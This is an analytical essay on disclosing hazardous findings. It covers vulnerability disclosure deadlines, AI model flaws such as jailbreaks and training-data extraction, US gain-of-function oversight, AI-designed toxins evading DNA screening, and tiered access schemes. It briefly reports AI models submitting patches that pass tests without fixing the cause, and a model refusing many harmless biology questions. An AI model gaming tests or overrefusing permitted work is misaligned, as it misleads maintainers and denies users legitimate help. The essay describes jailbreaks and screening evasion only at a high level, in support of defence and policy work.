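Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) relays VulnCheck's breakdown, in which 5,276 entries remained after duplicates and withdrawn entries were removed. Anthropic had marked 217 of these (about 4%) as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

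VulnCheck read the ledger too harshly when it called the result a staggering failure. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day counts 629 patches among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. The company does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that it reveals an entry's details only when the disclosure window closes, which may be well after the patch. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It therefore omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

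The number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic calls a finding a "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the rise means that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. VulnCheck also misreads this rise, taking it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waited. The rise is little evidence of whether outsiders had found the same flaws.

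The trend on the dashboard is still worrying. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next five months, the patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day while Anthropic reported more than twenty. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived.

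Many reports also reach maintainers unchecked. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, had 34 such findings to deal with in November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine had not yet been judged. This is a small sample from one heavily studied project, whose remaining flaws may be unusually hard to find. Even so, Stenberg's results show how unchecked reports shift the work of sorting real flaws from false ones to maintainers, who also have to write the patches.

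### Do fixed deadlines still make sense?

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both want shorter disclosure deadlines. Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both companies argue that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so a long embargo mainly protects attackers who already know about the flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure.

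Anthropic and Project Zero disagree on most other points. Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix severe flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, a delay that Project Zero now considers pointless. Anthropic also allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, whereas Project Zero wants a rule simple enough to automate.

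Vendors raised three objections to an immediate cut in Project Zero's disclosure deadline. They said that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers while companies were still improving their repair processes. Engineers would rush to fix whatever had a deadline, even if worse flaws were waiting. And a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero took these objections seriously enough to phase in the change over 14 months.

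Among maintainers, Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, has gone furthest in rejecting special treatment for private vulnerability reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that these reports used to deserve it because they offered rare insight and kept it confidential, but that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Maintainers still have to sort real flaws from false ones, fix them fast and prevent new ones. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer who saw probes within minutes of sharing a fix, also calls for faster patches and releases. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to design patches.

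These answers fit different kinds of project. A deadline presses a vendor to assign engineers it would rather use elsewhere, but it doesn't give a volunteer project more engineers. Suppose a volunteer project receives five valid reports a week and can fix two, always taking the oldest first. By the third week, a new report will wait more than 30 days, and by the ninth week more than 90. A shorter deadline would make unfixed flaws public sooner, but the project would still fix only two a week.

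A finder tracking thousands of unfixed flaws must either let deadlines slip or publish many of the flaws before they are fixed. Anthropic has already run into this problem. In November it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

Pacing the reports avoids that choice, but it leaves unreported flaws without a deadline, because the countdown starts only when the finder reports a flaw. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the company had reported 5,087 of them. Some of the rest are false or repeated, but Anthropic says many are confirmed flaws it has not had the capacity to report. If rediscovery is as common as both companies believe, those flaws are dangerous too.

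The shorter limits therefore depend on faster repair. Anthropic relies partly on AI for this, and sends a suggested patch with its reports where it can. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two leading models to patch six serious and complicated flaws under varied conditions. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six deliberately hard cases do not show how models handle ordinary bugs, and AI companies have since released stronger models. But a maintainer with a 30-day limit will be tempted to accept a plausible-looking patch without much checking.

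On balance, shorter deadlines make sense for large vendors, which can hire people and push updates to their users. For volunteer projects, the finder should first check its own reports and help with the repairs. A deadline for these projects works better if it is based on a pace they have agreed to.

### Flaws in AI models

Researchers have also tried coordinated disclosure for flaws in AI models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple request could make ChatGPT print passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the model still held the memorised text, and another request might extract it.

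Flaws in AI models are usually harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty line and replace it. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, exploits behaviour spread across billions of learned numbers. Developers can make the behaviour rarer by training against the prompt or filtering it, but they cannot prove that the behaviour is gone. If the weights are public, developers also cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

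The behaviour may also be intermittent, because models' output is usually partly random. If a jailbreak works 3% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it work, and would need about 100 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it once. An attacker can keep trying. A useful report therefore has to give the success rate, and also the exact version of the model, because the developer may have changed it since.

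People who find flaws in AI systems often don't know whom to tell. A harmful answer may be the fault of the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or both. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling more developers makes a leak more likely.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies modelled on software security. The first is a standard flaw report that would help developers reproduce and rank problems. The second is for companies to open broad disclosure programmes that borrow from bug bounties and legally protect good-faith testers. The third is a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer and other party affected by the flaw.

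AI companies have adopted bounties more readily than other parts of coordinated disclosure, but in a narrow form. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of dangerous questions. OpenAI required participants to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement keeps working attacks from the public, but it also stops the finder from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Google's AI bounty, launched that October, excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report them through the product's feedback button.

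The CERT Coordination Center has already done some of the proposed centre's work. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A shared notice reaches developers that a private bounty would not. It is less clear how long to delay such a notice, since the developers may never have a complete fix to release.

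## How governments oversee hazardous biology research

Nobody can patch a new pathogen as a vendor patches software, so governments have tried to step in earlier, sometimes before an experiment begins.

Governments can oversee hazardous biology research at four points. A funder can refuse to pay for the work, and the researchers' own institution can refuse to approve it. Safety rules and inspectors can govern how a laboratory conducts it. Finally, a journal or a government can try to keep hazardous details out of print. The American examples below come from *High Risk Research* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and from *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse.

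| Control point | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The funding agency or its parent department | From 2018 to mid-2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent four projects for special review. Three changed their plans to qualify for money, and one got none |
| Approval | A committee at the institution | NIH does not fund a proposal that the committee has turned down |
| Conduct | Safety committees and inspectors | Inspectors periodically visited the laboratories that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets |
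| Publication | Journals, sometimes on government advice | In 2011 the NSABB recommended removing details from two papers on those ferret experiments, then reversed itself |

No single US federal law covers laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may hold, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. Most other rules apply only to federally funded research.

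### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, 340 of them (59%) fatal. Some virologists thought the true fatality rate was much lower, because mild cases go uncounted. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so.

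Two teams showed that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. The US government had funded both projects. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted its paper to *Nature*.

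The journals' editors asked the NSABB for a security review. The board had no legal power over publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits for vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous", as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported. *Nature*'s editor called the recommendation unprecedented.

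In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they eventually extended the pause to a year. In February the two teams presented unpublished data and cleared up several points at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further corrections. The Scientist reported that the government agreed in April, and both papers appeared that year.

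The board changed its mind because most members concluded from the revised papers that the mutations had not produced a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. But six members who had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing thought that Fouchier's paper gave others instructions they could use directly. If experts with full access can disagree that much, an editor working alone has little chance of settling the question.

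### Why the publication stage was too late

By the time the board recommended removing details, Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked. That news was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Both teams had also used well-known techniques, so redaction would have hidden only part of what a skilled virologist needed. The modified viruses already existed too, and editing a manuscript could not prevent an accident in the laboratory that stored them.

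Redaction would have hurt defenders too. Health officials in countries where H5N1 circulates needed to know which mutations to look for, and the United States had no workable way to send the details only to them. The NSABB said that such a system was critically needed and that many of the obstacles were legal. It also feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be withholding useful information.

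The board concluded that reviewers should identify such hazards early in the research, long before anyone writes a paper. It had proposed an oversight system in 2007, but successive administrations gave no official response until the H5N1 dispute, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that a policy the government issued in March 2012 would have caught the H5N1 studies when the researchers first proposed them.

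Reviewing the papers led their authors to clarify them, and it remains the last safeguard when an experiment produces an unexpected hazard. When the danger is visible in the proposal, a funder can act before there is a virus that could escape or a result that could leak.

### From dual-use rules to a ban

The March 2012 policy covered federally funded research that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and that researchers expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The funding agency then weighed the risks and benefits and could refuse to fund the work. A companion policy in September 2014 set out what universities and other institutions had to do. Epstein considers the 2012 rules broad but shallow, because they held an experiment that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than one with much smaller risks.

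In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of NIH, adopted a stricter framework for funding H5N1 research. Proposals had to meet seven criteria and pass a review by officials above the funding agency. The most important criterion allowed researchers to create only viruses that could also arise through natural evolution, because studying a virus that would never otherwise exist protects people only from a threat that the research created. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle.

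Several accidents in 2014 shifted attention to how laboratories conducted their research. Leading government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced viruses, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories make serious mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential.

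In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" research. The term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and much of this work is harmless. The pause applied to experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and was to last until the government had a new policy. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework that required department-level review of research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential.

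The four projects in the table are the only ones NIH referred under that framework. For a rough sense of scale, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year on the agents covered by the dual-use rules, though that is a different category. Either very little research came near the threshold, or NIH was too slow to refer it. Outsiders can't tell which, and GAO faulted HHS for publishing too little about how its agencies review risks.

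In May 2024 the White House combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy that would take effect a year later. Epstein objected that it had dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a workshop of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording ambiguous and its requirements unfunded. One warned that two institutions would interpret the same rules in opposite ways.

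The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

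- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
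- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This second condition does the most to narrow the ban, since biologists often change a microbe's host range or drug resistance without endangering anyone. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Deciding whether the ban applies can therefore require the same kind of risk-benefit judgement as the older rules.

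Research that only might produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can receive funding once reviewers confirm that the ban does not cover it. A separate ban covers research in countries of concern, or with institutions or individuals of concern abroad.

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. The institution must attest that this statement is correct, and an official it designates must certify the application. If the project may meet one of the definitions, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan for reducing the risks.

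Federal agencies must set up a single "independent third-party review body" whose members include scientists, security specialists and government officials. It has 90 days to review a project, or 30 for urgent cases, and then sends a recommendation to the funding agency. It must publish its members' names and an annual report, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. The body is less independent than its name suggests, because the agencies that fund the research also create it and make the final decision.

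Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment, so violations could lead to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise such a result can also lead to penalties.

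**Publication.** The policy gives the government no veto over papers. It encourages journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The plan for reducing risks may also require them to alert publishers before submitting. These modest steps fit the policy's aim of settling matters before the work starts. The policy does not create the channel for sharing sensitive results that the NSABB called for in 2012.

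The ban does not cover purely computational research, including AI protein design, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make a computer-designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

Federal policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report their privately funded dangerous research every year, but it only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a review board by statute, but only for federally funded research.

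One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, and another gave them until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a page updated in the second half of November, still described the suspended NIH projects as on hold.

### The government's reasons and the researchers' objections

The government mainly argues that some experiments are too dangerous to run, whatever researchers might learn from them. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, adds that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective policies and restore public trust.

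GAO's review of the evidence supports concerns about risk more clearly than claims of benefit. Nearly everyone it consulted agreed that the research could lead to accidents or misuse. None of the publications it reviewed identified an outbreak that such research had definitely caused, although one of the eight experts it interviewed said the research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The eight split evenly on whether the work had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

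Microbiologists object mostly to the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the money should go into safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

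The wording worries even people who want tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The penalties make that fear plausible, because a researcher who could lose five years of funding for misjudging a vague definition has good reason to choose another subject.

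The critics' best evidence is the list of 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Officials chose those projects under the executive order, before the new definitions existed. Whether the review body lets them resume will therefore be an early test of the policy.

### What carries over to AI

Early control of biology research depends on government funding. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so a condition on its grants applies to universities across the country. Frontier AI companies mostly use their own money, so a five-year ban on grants would have little effect on them. To review their research before it starts, a government would need legislation or a condition on something else they want, such as federal contracts.

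Controls on how research is conducted would also be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can visit a biology laboratory and check who is allowed to handle the samples. A government could also inspect the large data centres needed to train frontier models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment with it on rented computers without registering anywhere.

Advance review works best when researchers know what they are trying to make. A proposal to train a model specifically for attacking computers would be easy to recognise. But developers often discover a general model's dangerous abilities only after training it. A committee could not have learned from a research proposal that Claude Mythos Preview would find thousands of flaws. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours is a more useful precedent for such surprises because it does not require anyone to predict them. To apply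 it, AI developers would need a designated body to report to and a clear description of what to report.

That description would be difficult to write. A list of pathogens is easy to check but misses anything new, which is one reason the United States has moved to a definition based on consequences. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) summarises the change. AI has no established list of dangerous capabilities comparable to the 15 agents. A rule covering any research that could contribute to serious harm would include a good deal of ordinary security testing, much as the 2025 suspension included tuberculosis research. The biosafety officers' request for precise definitions and worked examples applies at least as strongly to AI.

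The No Blue Sky principle has a rough equivalent in AI. Testing for an ability that other developers are likely to produce anyway warns defenders, but deliberately building one that would not otherwise exist may only add to the danger. Reviewers would need specific evidence that others are likely to produce the ability, just as they would for a claim that someone else will soon publish a result.

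The exemption for computer-only work is the part of biology oversight least suited to AI. A dangerous organism designed on a computer still has to be made in a laboratory, which gives regulators a second chance to intervene where their rules apply. Anyone who obtains working code for a software attack can run it without a comparable step.

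## Sharing hazardous findings only with vetted researchers

In 2012 the NSABB asked journals to leave out some details of the H5N1 experiments. It wanted health officials to have those details, but the United States had no workable way to send them. Tiered access is an attempt to provide one. The holder of a hazardous result sorts the material by how much harm it could do, then gives each tier only to people who pass the check for that tier. *Science* accepted a paper on these terms in October 2025, apparently the first leading journal to do so, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

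### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Scientists who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Major companies check the customer and the requested sequence to prevent people from buying the gene for a known toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, whether free AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get past the sequence check. Wittmann used the tools to redesign the poison ricin in thousands of ways, all on a computer. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of these versions escaped detection at two major companies.

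Horvitz and Wittmann had done the work as a case study for a workshop that October. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* recounts that Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, arrived with the paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

Microsoft and its partners then handled the flaw roughly as a software company handles a serious bug, working in confidence for ten months with the makers of screening software, DNA companies and government officials. The first fixes, for ricin, took a week or two. To see whether the fixes worked more generally, the team extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 designs. In July 2024 the team briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and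 told them where to get the updated software. The public first learned of the flaw from a preprint that December.

Before the fix, detection rates varied widely between tools. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that some tools had flagged barely any of the designs most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the tools caught an average of 97% of those designs after the fix, so about one in thirty still got through. The 97% figure depends on computer predictions of which designs would work, because nobody made any of the toxins.

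In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tried the same approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software. The flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than the first results suggested.

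### How the access scheme works

The team wrote its paper within a month, then spent a year and a half or more deciding what to put in it. Some officials and biosecurity experts advised that nobody should ever share such information, because misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it. The team sent *Science* a cautious version, which the journal rejected because the description was too vague for readers to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since replication by the wrong people was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

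To break the deadlock, Horvitz's team proposed a permanent gatekeeper. It chose the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit launched in 2024 that also provides free screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The process has five steps:

1. The authors sort the material. For each item, they asked what harm someone could do with it, and whether publishing it would add to the risk when the design tools were already public. They published whatever passed that test and put the rest in three tiers. The lowest holds the redesigned sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the highest holds the code.
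2. An applicant tells IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. A successful applicant signs a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. IBBIS releases the material that the applicant needs and has permission to see.
5. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

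Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so that the reviews would not stop when a grant ran out. The idea came from a Stanford University study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the result in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Despite the use of a gatekeeper, the paper included a good deal of information that the preprint had left out. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that scientists had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which had contained little data.

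Despite the restrictions, a skilled person could repeat the work without asking IBBIS, because all the design tools were open source. Alexanian claimed only that the withheld material might help an attacker. The scheme mainly hinders people who could use finished sequences or code but could not produce them, much like the attackers of moderate ability in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

Declassification will probably be the hardest step to get right. Once every company has updated its software, a record of what the old version missed is much less useful to attackers, which would be a good reason to release it. But companies outside the consortium may be slow to update, and IBBIS cannot take the record back if it releases it too early.

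### Biosecurity Data Levels

The Paraphrase team restricted the by-products of a single study, while Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, want to restrict a whole class of data before anyone trains an AI model on it. They fear that a model trained on detailed measurements of dangerous viruses could help someone design worse ones. The evidence so far is suggestive. Two biological models performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls of this kind.

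The February 2026 proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), each with its own controls.

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
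| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | People with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | People with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | People who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would normally send their code to a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system that holds the data, instead of receiving a copy of the data. They could take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this works for training large AI models.

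The proposal covers only new data, and its restrictions would lift for any pathogen that causes a serious outbreak. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting any data. A committee would check each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Unlike most federal biology rules, these would also bind private laboratories.

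Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for judgement. They criticise federal policies for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they define their own four restricted levels with the same phrase. They leave the board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until somebody writes those lists, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

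It is also uncertain which data need to be controlled. The levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a model than genetic sequences alone. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the controls would protect very little unless they covered far more data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, also considers it an open question how broad such controls need to be.

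### BioTIER

The same sorting can decide what an AI model tells its users. In July 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio released a set of 542 questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology and answer harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide the questions into three sets and recommend a different policy for each:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions) covers a very narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a pandemic or similar disaster. Developers should remove it from training data, and models should refuse to discuss it with anyone except researchers who are testing whether the removal worked.
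- Biomedical DURC (149 questions) covers dual-use research of concern. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work should be able to get answers, but the general public should not.
- Related Biology (144 questions) covers ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer.

SecureBio restricts its own materials as well. AI developers can use its questions to test models before release, and other organisations can ask for the data if they have a track record in AI safety research. Most of the 52 models the team tested answered every question on one subject. The team published this finding but identified the subject only by a code. Naming it would have told attackers where to look. Keeping the questions private also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, and the team held back an extra set of questions to detect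 such training.

The results show why a middle tier would be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions close to the boundary. A developer that cannot tell a virologist from a member of the public has to either refuse both or answer both.

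But one developer's tiers give little protection if another developer has none. The most permissive model in the study answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. SecureBio measured whether models gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, so the count is an upper limit on the help an attacker would get. Even so, someone refused by one model can often get an answer from another. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a minimum standard.

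### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. It published an overall grade for each model and, for each of eleven categories of harm, the average result across all eight models. It did not publish each model's results by category, so readers can't find out which model gives the most help with weapons.

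The main reason was accuracy. A member organisation had suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition but could not meet it. With only 24 starting questions per category, a model that answered 6 unsafely could plausibly have a true rate of unsafe answers anywhere from about 12% to 45%. The AI judges that scored the answers also made more mistakes than MLCommons had aimed for, and because they gave only safe-or-unsafe verdicts, MLCommons could not include their uncertainty in the margin.

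MLCommons plans to publish most of these results once it can measure them better. Results on weapons capable of mass harm will probably remain unpublished, because the worst outcome is catastrophic and specialist knowledge is the main thing attackers lack. MLCommons expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation, since child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such exploitation would find them valuable. Both categories received equally close scrutiny, but the decisions differ because MLCommons considered who would use the results.

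The consortium also withholds the jailbreaks, its code and parts of its scoring system. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. The developers of the tested models get only a general account of what went wrong, because a developer with the exact prompts could train a model to resist only those prompts.

Both groups published an overall result for each model, but BioTIER also published how each model does on a single type of hazard, which MLCommons withheld. It gave each model's refusal rate on dangerous biology, along with a public tracker, to put pressure on lax developers. BioTIER had more data, having put 398 restricted questions to each model ten times. But when it retested four leading models weeks later, the rates for three had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points. The published margins of error cover variation between runs, not later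 changes by developers, so an accurate ranking can soon be out of date. Publishing the ranking also gives attackers a list of permissive models, although they could make their own by trying a few questions on each. The pressure on developers seems worth that risk for a general refusal rate, but the case is weaker for a breakdown by subject, which would be more useful to attackers.

### Who gets in, and who decides

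Every vetting scheme excludes some people who would have used the material well. Affiliation with a recognised institution is the easiest credential to check, which puts independent researchers and people from little-known universities at a disadvantage. SecureBio's preference for organisations with a track record makes it hard for newcomers to build a track record of their own.

To limit this problem, IBBIS assumes that most applicants should succeed. Alexanian described the approach as a question "not of what gets you in but what gets you out". Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one, and anyone IBBIS turns down gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. This is more generous than the Grover team's procedure, which was mostly to look up applicants' names online.

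Reviewers can check identity much more easily than intent. Marshall and colleagues warn that users could share their credentials or impersonate a scientist, and say that nobody has systematically built the infrastructure for verifying users of biological AI. Even real credentials don't guarantee good intent. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, count insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around verification and monitoring.

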